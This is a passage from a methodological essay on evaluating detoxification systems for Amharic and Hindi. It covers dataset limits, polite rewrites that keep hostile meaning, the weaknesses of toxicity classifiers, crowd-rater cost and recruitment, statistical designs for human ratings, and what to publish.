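The test covers profanity, not abuse in general. The organisers' definition of toxicity excludes hateful direct insults, and they also dropped posts that annotators considered impossible to detoxify. Only about a third of the Amharic tweets that the lecturers reviewed ended up in the dataset, so if ZhongyuLuo improves about 75% of tweets of this kind, it improves about a quarter of those reviewed. The test provides no evidence about the two-thirds that were left out, which included both harmless tweets and hate speech. The organisers don't report how many of each there were.

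The boundary was also looser in practice than the definition suggests. Dementieva and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the most frequent toxic expressions in each language. The top five in Amharic mean "dumb", "idiot", "dog", "devil" and "trash". None of these is an obscenity, and most are everyday words that become offensive when applied to a person, so many of the Amharic tweets probably insult someone directly. Such words also cause problems for a system like Delete, since removing every "dog" would damage harmless sentences.

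Some hateful or violent material also got into the data for other languages. One German source consisted of posts that two experts had both labelled as hate speech. The raters' interface included an English item expressing a wish for a man to be beaten and raped. But the organisers published no separate scores for such sentences, so the results can't show how well any system handles threats or hate speech.

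Human evaluation can include sentences that have no acceptable rewrite. In *DetoxLLM* (2024), a study of English detoxification, four fluent speakers rated outputs for 200 texts. If a text could be detoxified, they graded the rewrite from A to D. If it could not, they used only two categories, one for non-toxic outputs and one for toxic or generic outputs. On texts that could not be detoxified, the study's model produced 55% less toxic output than an earlier system. For Amharic hate speech, a separate score of this kind would be more useful than J, which gives a system credit for preserving the hateful message.

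### Hostile meaning in polite words

A rewrite can do well on every criterion and still be hostile, as the organisers' sample Amharic pair shows. The original is አንተ ቆሻሻ በዚህ ወቅት አይንህን ማየት አልፈልግም ("You trash, I don't want to see your face [literally 'your eye'] right now"). The human reference is አንተ ጥሩ ሰው አይደለህም በዚህ ወቅት አንተን ማየት አልፈልግም ("You are not a good person, I don't want to see you right now").

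A rater would probably find the original more offensive than the rewrite, agree that their meanings are close and find no grammatical errors. These answers would be reasonable and would give the rewrite full marks. But the person addressed would still learn that the writer thinks badly of them and wants them gone. "You are not a good person" is arguably a more serious accusation than "trash", because it is a considered moral judgement, while "trash" can be said in anger.

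Other examples from the project have the same problem. In an English pair from the raters' interface, "your lying crazy leader who loves himself and nobody else" becomes "their lying and selfish leader", which still accuses a politician of lying.

A more troubling example is one that Dementieva and colleagues included in their GPT-4 prompt to show good detoxification. The original comment is that a man "should have been taken to api", where he would be at home with "all the other knuckleheads". The rewrite drops "knuckleheads" but keeps the idea that he would fit in there. "Api" is probably the Alaska Psychiatric Institute, in which case the rewrite still mocks both the man and psychiatric patients. A language model trained or prompted with such examples will learn to remove rude words but keep the insult.

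The dataset paper acknowledges that some reference texts keep "negative or critical undertones". GPT-4 rated the toxicity of the original and the reference in each pair as low, medium or high, and in every language the level fell from high to medium or low.

### Should a rewrite keep the message?

People are entitled to be angry, and a hostile message can contain a fair complaint. If a system turned "this corrupt idiot stole our money" into "I have some concerns about the budget", it would mislead readers about what the writer thinks. This is the best reason to require that rewrites preserve meaning, especially if the tool only suggests them to the writer, as the TextDetox researchers recommend.

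The objection is that the target never agreed to receive the message in any form. A threat is still a threat when it is worded politely, and the rewording may make it more dangerous. Moderation systems find abuse partly by its vocabulary, so a tool that removes the vocabulary and keeps the meaning can help abuse get past them. A good detoxifier would turn explicit hate speech into implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge instead of slurs. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech.

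How much meaning preservation should count depends on whose text it is and who will read it. It matters a great deal to someone about to post an angry complaint. When a streaming service softens dialogue for children, losing part of an insult matters little. A customer-support chatbot's abusive draft expresses no person's opinion, but any useful information in it should be kept. A threat has no meaning worth preserving, so the system should decline to rewrite it. J gives meaning the same role in all these cases, so it can't rank systems correctly for all of them.

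### Checks on language models' own output

When developers try to make a language model less toxic, there is no original message to preserve, so the evaluation depends almost entirely on the toxicity measure. An English study by Welbl and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. They tested three methods, alone and in combination, on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs during generation, and steering its internal calculations away from toxic text.

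This worked very well by the automatic measure. The researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often Perspective scored at least one of them above 0.5 for toxicity. With toxic prompts, that happened 87% of the time for the original model and 8% for the strongest combinations.

They then had at least three human annotators judge whether each of 300 continuations per setting added to the toxicity of the prompt. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, so the annotators often disagreed. On average, both their ratings and Perspective's scores showed that the methods reduced toxicity. But among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the annotators found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms.

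Part of the explanation is that the same classifier's flags are less often correct when toxic text is rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's outputs are toxic, the classifier flags 16% of all outputs correctly and 1.6% wrongly, so 91% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces toxic outputs to 1%, the classifier flags 0.8% of all outputs correctly and about 2% wrongly, so only 29% of its flags are correct and its score mostly reflects its mistakes.

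The mistakes also followed a pattern. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further optimisation against the classifier would have taught the model to avoid the subject. Automatically measured toxicity was 22% when the prompts were tweets in African-American English and 14% when they were tweets in white-aligned English. Human annotators found similar, very low levels for both groups, but they rated only 100 samples from each.

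Hartmann and colleagues later reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective classifier and found 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Using it for both evaluation and filtering hides its errors. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text about gay people, filtering removes that text from the training data. The resulting model writes less about gay people, and Perspective then gives it a better score.

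Classifiers also don't always err in the same direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that two common toxicity classifiers scored English sentences lower than people did, whereas Perspective's high scores in the 2021 study were mostly too high. A developer needs human ratings of the model's own output to correct for such errors.

This applies even more to Hindi and Amharic, where automatic scoring is less well tested. English findings about where classifiers and raters disagree may not carry over, and the TukaBench results suggest that findings don't transfer reliably even between African languages. The TextDetox ratings can't fill this gap because they cover rewrites of people's posts. Dementieva and colleagues note that researchers had used English detoxification pairs to make language models less toxic, but leave the same experiment in other languages to future work.

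### Which classifiers cover Hindi and Amharic?

Perspective scores text in Hindi and Hinglish but not Amharic, according to the list of 18 languages in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and will not help users move to another tool.

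After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a Hindi evaluation based on Perspective. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of English prompts with a later version. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a related benchmark changed. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will help people study old results but don't cover new rewrites.

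Perspective's scores were also hard to compare between languages. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective rated German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, even when the texts were translations of each other. A cut-off of 0.5 may therefore not represent the same level of toxicity in Hindi as in English, and an apparent difference in toxicity between the two could come from the classifier. The German result doesn't show that Hindi scores are too high or too low.

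Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, supports Hindi but not Amharic. The TextDetox classifier covers both and is free to download, so researchers can keep a fixed copy and repeat their measurements, but it is not very accurate, especially on Hindi rewrites. The Llama judge from 2025 also covers both languages. It was trained on the pairwise votes, so it can estimate whether a rewrite is less offensive than the original, but not whether it is acceptable to publish.

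## How should a human evaluation be run when raters are scarce?

In the 2024 design, three raters each answered three questions per rewrite, for 100 rewrites from each of 18 systems. That makes 16,200 judgements each for Amharic and Hindi, plus 900 per language for the human references.

### Workload and cost

The work was cheap, at about $117 per language for 1,800 rewrites. This estimate uses the prices listed on the English task pages that Dementieva and colleagues reproduce, which are 2.6 cents per item for toxicity, 1.6 for meaning and 2.3 for fluency. These prices must cover all three raters, because the totals spent on batches of 100 items were only $1.88, $1.13 and $1.66. The listed prices come to more than these totals, presumably because they include the platform's fee. Raters receive about $84 of the $117, or half a cent per judgement.

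Paying raters properly would not cost much either. The trained Amharic annotators of 2023 labelled a tweet every 24 seconds, and at that pace 16,200 judgements would take 108 hours. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* paid its crowd workers at least £7.50 an hour, and 108 hours at that rate would cost £810.

Raters are hard to find. The only detailed account of recruiting them for Amharic comes from a 2022 Toloka project by Ayele and colleagues. Restricting the task by country brought no workers, and lifting the restriction brought many who may not have known the language. The researchers list low pay, little training and a shortage of annotators as possible reasons for the poor agreement between raters. No similar account exists for the Hindi raters.

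The platforms have also changed since then. *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Mechanical Turk, once the best-known crowdsourcing site, has a closing date of September 30, 2026. It also cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the site's workers used AI to do their tasks. Toloka has launched a new self-serve platform (*Expert human data is now available to all*), so a repeat of the 2024 evaluation might not reach the same workers.

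Raters who paste their tasks into a chatbot are harder to catch than those who used Google Translate in 2022, because current models can pass most language tests and raters using the same model would agree closely with each other. For Amharic, recruiting a small group of people the researchers have met, perhaps through universities, is probably safer than open crowdsourcing. Fifteen raters could do the whole job in about seven hours each.

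Researchers can also reduce the number of judgements needed. If two systems produce the same rewrite, raters can score it once for both, which prevents identical text from getting different scores. Researchers can drop clearly failing systems early. The two weakest Amharic systems scored below 0.15 on human J, and 30 sentences would have been enough to show that they were far behind. Stopping after those 30 would have saved 1,260 judgements.

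### More sentences or more raters per sentence?

A system's average score is uncertain because some sentences are harder than others and because raters differ on the same sentence. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, give the variance for one rating per sentence. With k raters for each of n sentences, it becomes

Variance = σₛ²/n + σᵣ²/(nk)

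Here σₛ² is the variance between sentences and σᵣ² is the variance between raters' answers to the same sentence. More sentences reduce both terms, while more raters per sentence reduce only the second. With a fixed budget of n × k votes, the second term stays the same however the votes are divided, so the error is smallest with one rater per sentence, which allows the most sentences.

Suppose there are 300 votes on whether a system preserves meaning, and 90% are "yes". The total variance of a vote is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Chaganty and colleagues found that σᵣ² was 0.6 to 1.2 times σₛ² for most of their questions about summaries and answers, so it is reasonable to assume that each is half the total, or 0.045.

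| Use of 300 votes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 60 sentences, 5 raters each | 0.030 |
| 100 sentences, 3 raters each | 0.024 |
| 150 sentences, 2 raters each | 0.021 |
| 200 sentences, 50 with 3 raters and 150 with 1 | 0.020 |
| 300 sentences, 1 rater each | 0.017 |

Rating 300 sentences once each, instead of 100 sentences three times each, halves the variance with the same number of ratings. With three ratings per sentence, halving the variance would take twice the budget. Experiments also support single ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that collecting one judgement per summary gave more reliable comparisons for the same money, and Riley and colleagues found that rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice.

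However, one rating per sentence gives no information about agreement between raters. The mixed design in the table still has three raters for 50 sentences, which is enough to calculate a rough agreement coefficient, and it is still more precise than the 2024 design. Its scores for meaning wouldn't be directly comparable with those from 2024, which seem to be majority votes.

The total number of raters can matter more than the number per sentence. The formula treats votes as independent, but one lenient rater may cast hundreds of them. If raters' pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, this adds 0.05²/m to the variance, where m is the total number of raters. With five raters, this is 0.0005, which is more than the variance of 0.0003 for 300 single ratings. With 15 raters, it falls to 0.00017.

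Ignoring this effect produces false findings. In simulations based on its summary ratings, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that standard tests could report up to eight times as many false differences as they should. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used toxicity ratings of social-media comments to simulate a comparison between two models, one of which had 30% of its answers altered at random. They needed 500 ratings to detect the worse model by its accuracy when they treated the raters of each comment as unrelated, but 2,500 when they accounted for the same people rating whole batches of 20 comments.

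Pandita and colleagues seem to contradict the formula by recommending more raters per item, partly because some of their measures test whether a model reproduces the full spread of human opinion on an item, which one vote can't show. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise finds that the better choice depends on the measure. More items are better for counting which model wins on each item, while more ratings per item are better for measuring the average error in predicting people's ratings. TextDetox scores are averages over sentences, so they benefit most from more sentences.

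A practical design would give each of 15 raters a different set of 20 sentences and have them judge all 18 systems' rewrites of those sentences on all three questions. That makes 1,080 judgements per person and 16,200 in total, the same total as in 2024, but covers 300 sentences. Because each rater would judge every system, differences in strictness between raters would mostly cancel when the systems are compared. The rewrites should appear in random order, and the three questions should be asked in separate sessions so that a rater's dislike of one fault doesn't affect their other answers.

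### Four kinds of control item

The known-answer tasks of 2024 could remove careless raters, but such tasks do less to reveal a fault that most raters share, such as a low standard for meaning. Four kinds of control item would have exposed the problems that the published scores only hint at:

| Control | What it measures | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | Attention, and chance error in fluency ratings | Raters call one of two identical texts more offensive, or less fluent, over 10% of the time |
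| Human references | The highest score that good rewrites can get | Raters say that over 10% lose the meaning |
| Fluent rewrites with altered meaning | Leniency about meaning | Raters accept over 20% |
| Repeated items | Each rater's consistency | A rater changes 5 or more of 20 yes-or-no answers |

The limits are judgement calls, and some may need adjusting after a pilot. Researchers can replace a single rater who exceeds a limit. If the raters as a group exceed one, the researchers should stop and revise the question or the instructions before paying for more ratings.

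For unchanged copies, the share of "none" answers is needed alongside the average toxicity score to tell careful raters from those who click on one of the two texts at random. Both will score the copies 0.5 on average, but the careful rater always answers "none". The Chinese near-copies of 2024 would have exceeded the limit for fluency, which is a reason to show raters both texts side by side.

A low score for the human references can mean that the references are poor or that raters treat any rewording as a change of meaning. An independent speaker of the language can read the rejected pairs and judge which explanation is right. Based on the LLM judge's scores, the 2025 Hebrew references would have scored very low with human raters.

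A native speaker can make the third control by changing one important fact in each of 50 good references. Each changed sentence must stay fluent and polite so that raters have no other reason to reject it.

The acceptance rates for references and altered sentences also allow a correction to the scores for meaning. If raters accept a share s of good rewrites and a share a of bad ones, then

True share = (observed share − a) / (s − a)

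The Amharic raters accepted 94% of the rewrites by nlp_enjoyers and 99% of the references. If they had also been shown deliberately altered sentences and accepted half of them, the true share of acceptable rewrites by nlp_enjoyers would be (0.94 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50), or 0.90. If they had accepted 80%, it would be 0.74. The correction is only approximate because deliberate changes may be easier to notice than a system's mistakes.

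Each rater should see some items again after a break. A careful rater who changes 10% of answers has about a 4% chance of changing five or more out of 20, while a rater guessing at random has a 99% chance. A rater who always answers "yes" never changes an answer, so this control works only when combined with the altered sentences. Giving some of the repeated items to other raters would also show whether standards differ between sessions or groups.

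All four controls belong in a small pilot as well as in the main study.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few ratings

Automatic metrics cover all 600 test sentences but may be badly wrong on average, while raters' averages depend on which 100 sentences they happened to see. Statisticians combine such data with control variates, which use a cheap measurement to correct for an unusual sample. Prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to the predictions of machine-learning models. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

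Corrected score = human average + λ × (metric average on unrated sentences − metric average on rated sentences)

Suppose raters accept 80% of a system's rewrites of 100 sentences. The metric averages 0.70 on those sentences and 0.66 on the other 500, so the rated sentences were probably slightly easier than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the corrected score is 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.66 − 0.70) = 0.78. The correction uses only the difference between the metric's two averages, so it still works if the metric is far too high or too low overall. The weight λ depends on how closely the metric follows the ratings and should be near zero for a useless metric.

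With an unlimited supply of unrated sentences, the number of ratings needed falls by the square of the correlation between metric and ratings. With a fixed test set the saving is smaller, and for 600 sentences the formula by Chen and colleagues gives these figures:

| Correlation with ratings | Rated sentences needed to match 100, unlimited supply | The same, 600 sentences in total |
|---|---|---|
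| 0.2 | 96 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 86 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 56 |

The correlation in the table is between the metric and the ratings as collected, which include rater noise. If a metric has a correlation of 0.7 with the average opinion of many people, and ratings of the same sentence vary as much as average ratings vary between sentences, its correlation with single ratings is only about 0.5. The saving then falls from 49% to 25%. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7–13% in their tests on summaries and answers to questions.

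Results have been somewhat better in machine translation. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) combined control variates with stratified sampling, which divides the test set into groups of similar items and samples from each. This reduced the average error of estimated scores by up to 20%, using metrics that correlated with the ratings at 0.28 to 0.47. But the results varied so much between samples that the method can't be relied on to reduce raters' work by a similar amount.

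Stratified sampling is easy to adapt to detoxification. The researchers could sort the 600 toxic originals by length or classifier score, divide them into five groups of 120 and draw 20 from each. They should sort the originals rather than the rewrites, so that raters judge every system on the same sentences.

Using a weak metric can increase the number of human ratings needed. The original method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) effectively fixes λ at 1. In a test on deforestation data with a poor model, it needed 40 labels where ordinary averaging needed 35. Later versions estimate λ from the ratings, but that estimate has errors too. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the correction helps only if the correlation between the metric and the ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 rated sentences and 0.24 for 20. A safer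 version estimates λ on one half of the ratings and applies it to the other half, which raises the thresholds to 0.14 and 0.35.

A correlation of 0.3, just above the threshold, saves only about eight sentences in 100. That hardly justifies the extra analysis, so metrics with weaker correlations are best left out. This probably rules out correcting Hindi fluency scores, because Protasov and colleagues found only weak correlations there for the XCOMET metrics. Correcting toxicity scores is more promising, since the best LLM judges had correlations of about 0.7 in some languages. These are rank correlations, so they only roughly indicate the savings from the formula.

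For comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their metric scores. A metric's scores may reflect which sentences are hard for every system without showing which of two rewrites is better. The metric would then improve the estimate of each system's score but not the estimate of the difference between them. The correction also estimates the scores the same raters would have given the remaining sentences, so if those raters are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high as well.

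### Scales, pairwise choices and marking errors

Whether raters should rank or score texts depends on how common the fault is. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* had 60 people judge summaries by ranking them or scoring them from 1 to 7. For coherence, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.43 with ranking and only 0.22 with scoring. For repetition, ranking was worse, at 0.18 against 0.27. Most summaries had no repetition, and raters who must rank equally good texts can only do so arbitrarily.

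For detoxification, this suggests asking raters which of two texts is more toxic, with ties allowed, because the original and the rewrite usually differ in toxicity. Hindi fluency is more like repetition in that most rewrites have no faults, so a short scale or a side-by-side question with a "no difference" option should work better than a forced ranking.

There is little evidence from low-resource languages, and nobody seems to have compared rating formats on the same Amharic or Hindi rewrites. The closest evidence comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose five-point scale revealed a failure in Hindi that pairwise scores would have partly hidden. The two formats can complement each other, and also asking raters whether each rewrite is offensive on its own would have added about $47 per language at the 2024 English price for toxicity judgments.

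Marking errors takes more effort but gives more information. In a translation method called MQM, trained annotators mark each error and its severity. Saldías and colleagues describe it as more accurate than scoring by crowd workers, but potentially much slower and more expensive. For detoxification, raters could mark words that are still offensive, facts that the rewrite lost or added, and grammatical mistakes. These marks would show whether a system dropped a minor detail or reversed the message, which a yes-or-no answer about meaning doesn't.

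Another option is to have raters correct the text and to count their edits. In the study by Chaganty and colleagues, this reduced the variance between raters about threefold compared with scores from 1 to 3, from 1.00 to 0.36 times the variance between sentences. It also raised the price from $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. If the variance between sentences counts the same in both formats, editing needs about 68% as many items for the same precision but costs 1.8 times as much overall. The extra cost may still be worthwhile in Amharic or Hindi, where each test sentence has only one human reference, because every corrected rewrite adds another.

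With few raters, a sensible compromise is to ask them simple questions about every rewrite and have two or three trained speakers mark errors in a random subset of perhaps 50 per system.

### What to publish

Many evaluations leave out basic facts. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* examined 58 papers with human evaluations and found that 32 didn't give the total number of raters. Only 26 of the 95 studies in those papers described their design in full. The TextDetox overview has similar gaps for Amharic and Hindi. A report on a new evaluation should include:

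- Every raw vote, with the sentence, the system, the question, the order of the texts and an anonymous code that stays the same for each rater. Without the codes, nobody can estimate how much a few lenient people affected the scores.
- The number of raters for each question, how the researchers found and tested them, what they paid, and how many people they excluded and why.
- Raters' first language, region and dialect, and how the researchers checked that they could read the language.
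- Agreement for each question, reported separately for "yes" and "no" where one answer is rare, along with the results of all the control items.
- Intervals for every score and for the differences between systems, calculated by resampling both sentences and raters.
- Toxicity, meaning and fluency as separate scores, with the exact formula for any joint score.

Publishing raters' background details can put them at risk, especially in Ethiopia, where many offensive tweets concern politics or ethnicity. If only five people rated the Amharic text, their region, age and profession could be enough to identify them. Researchers can publish these details as group totals and keep them separate from the individual votes. They should also tell raters before they start what will be published.
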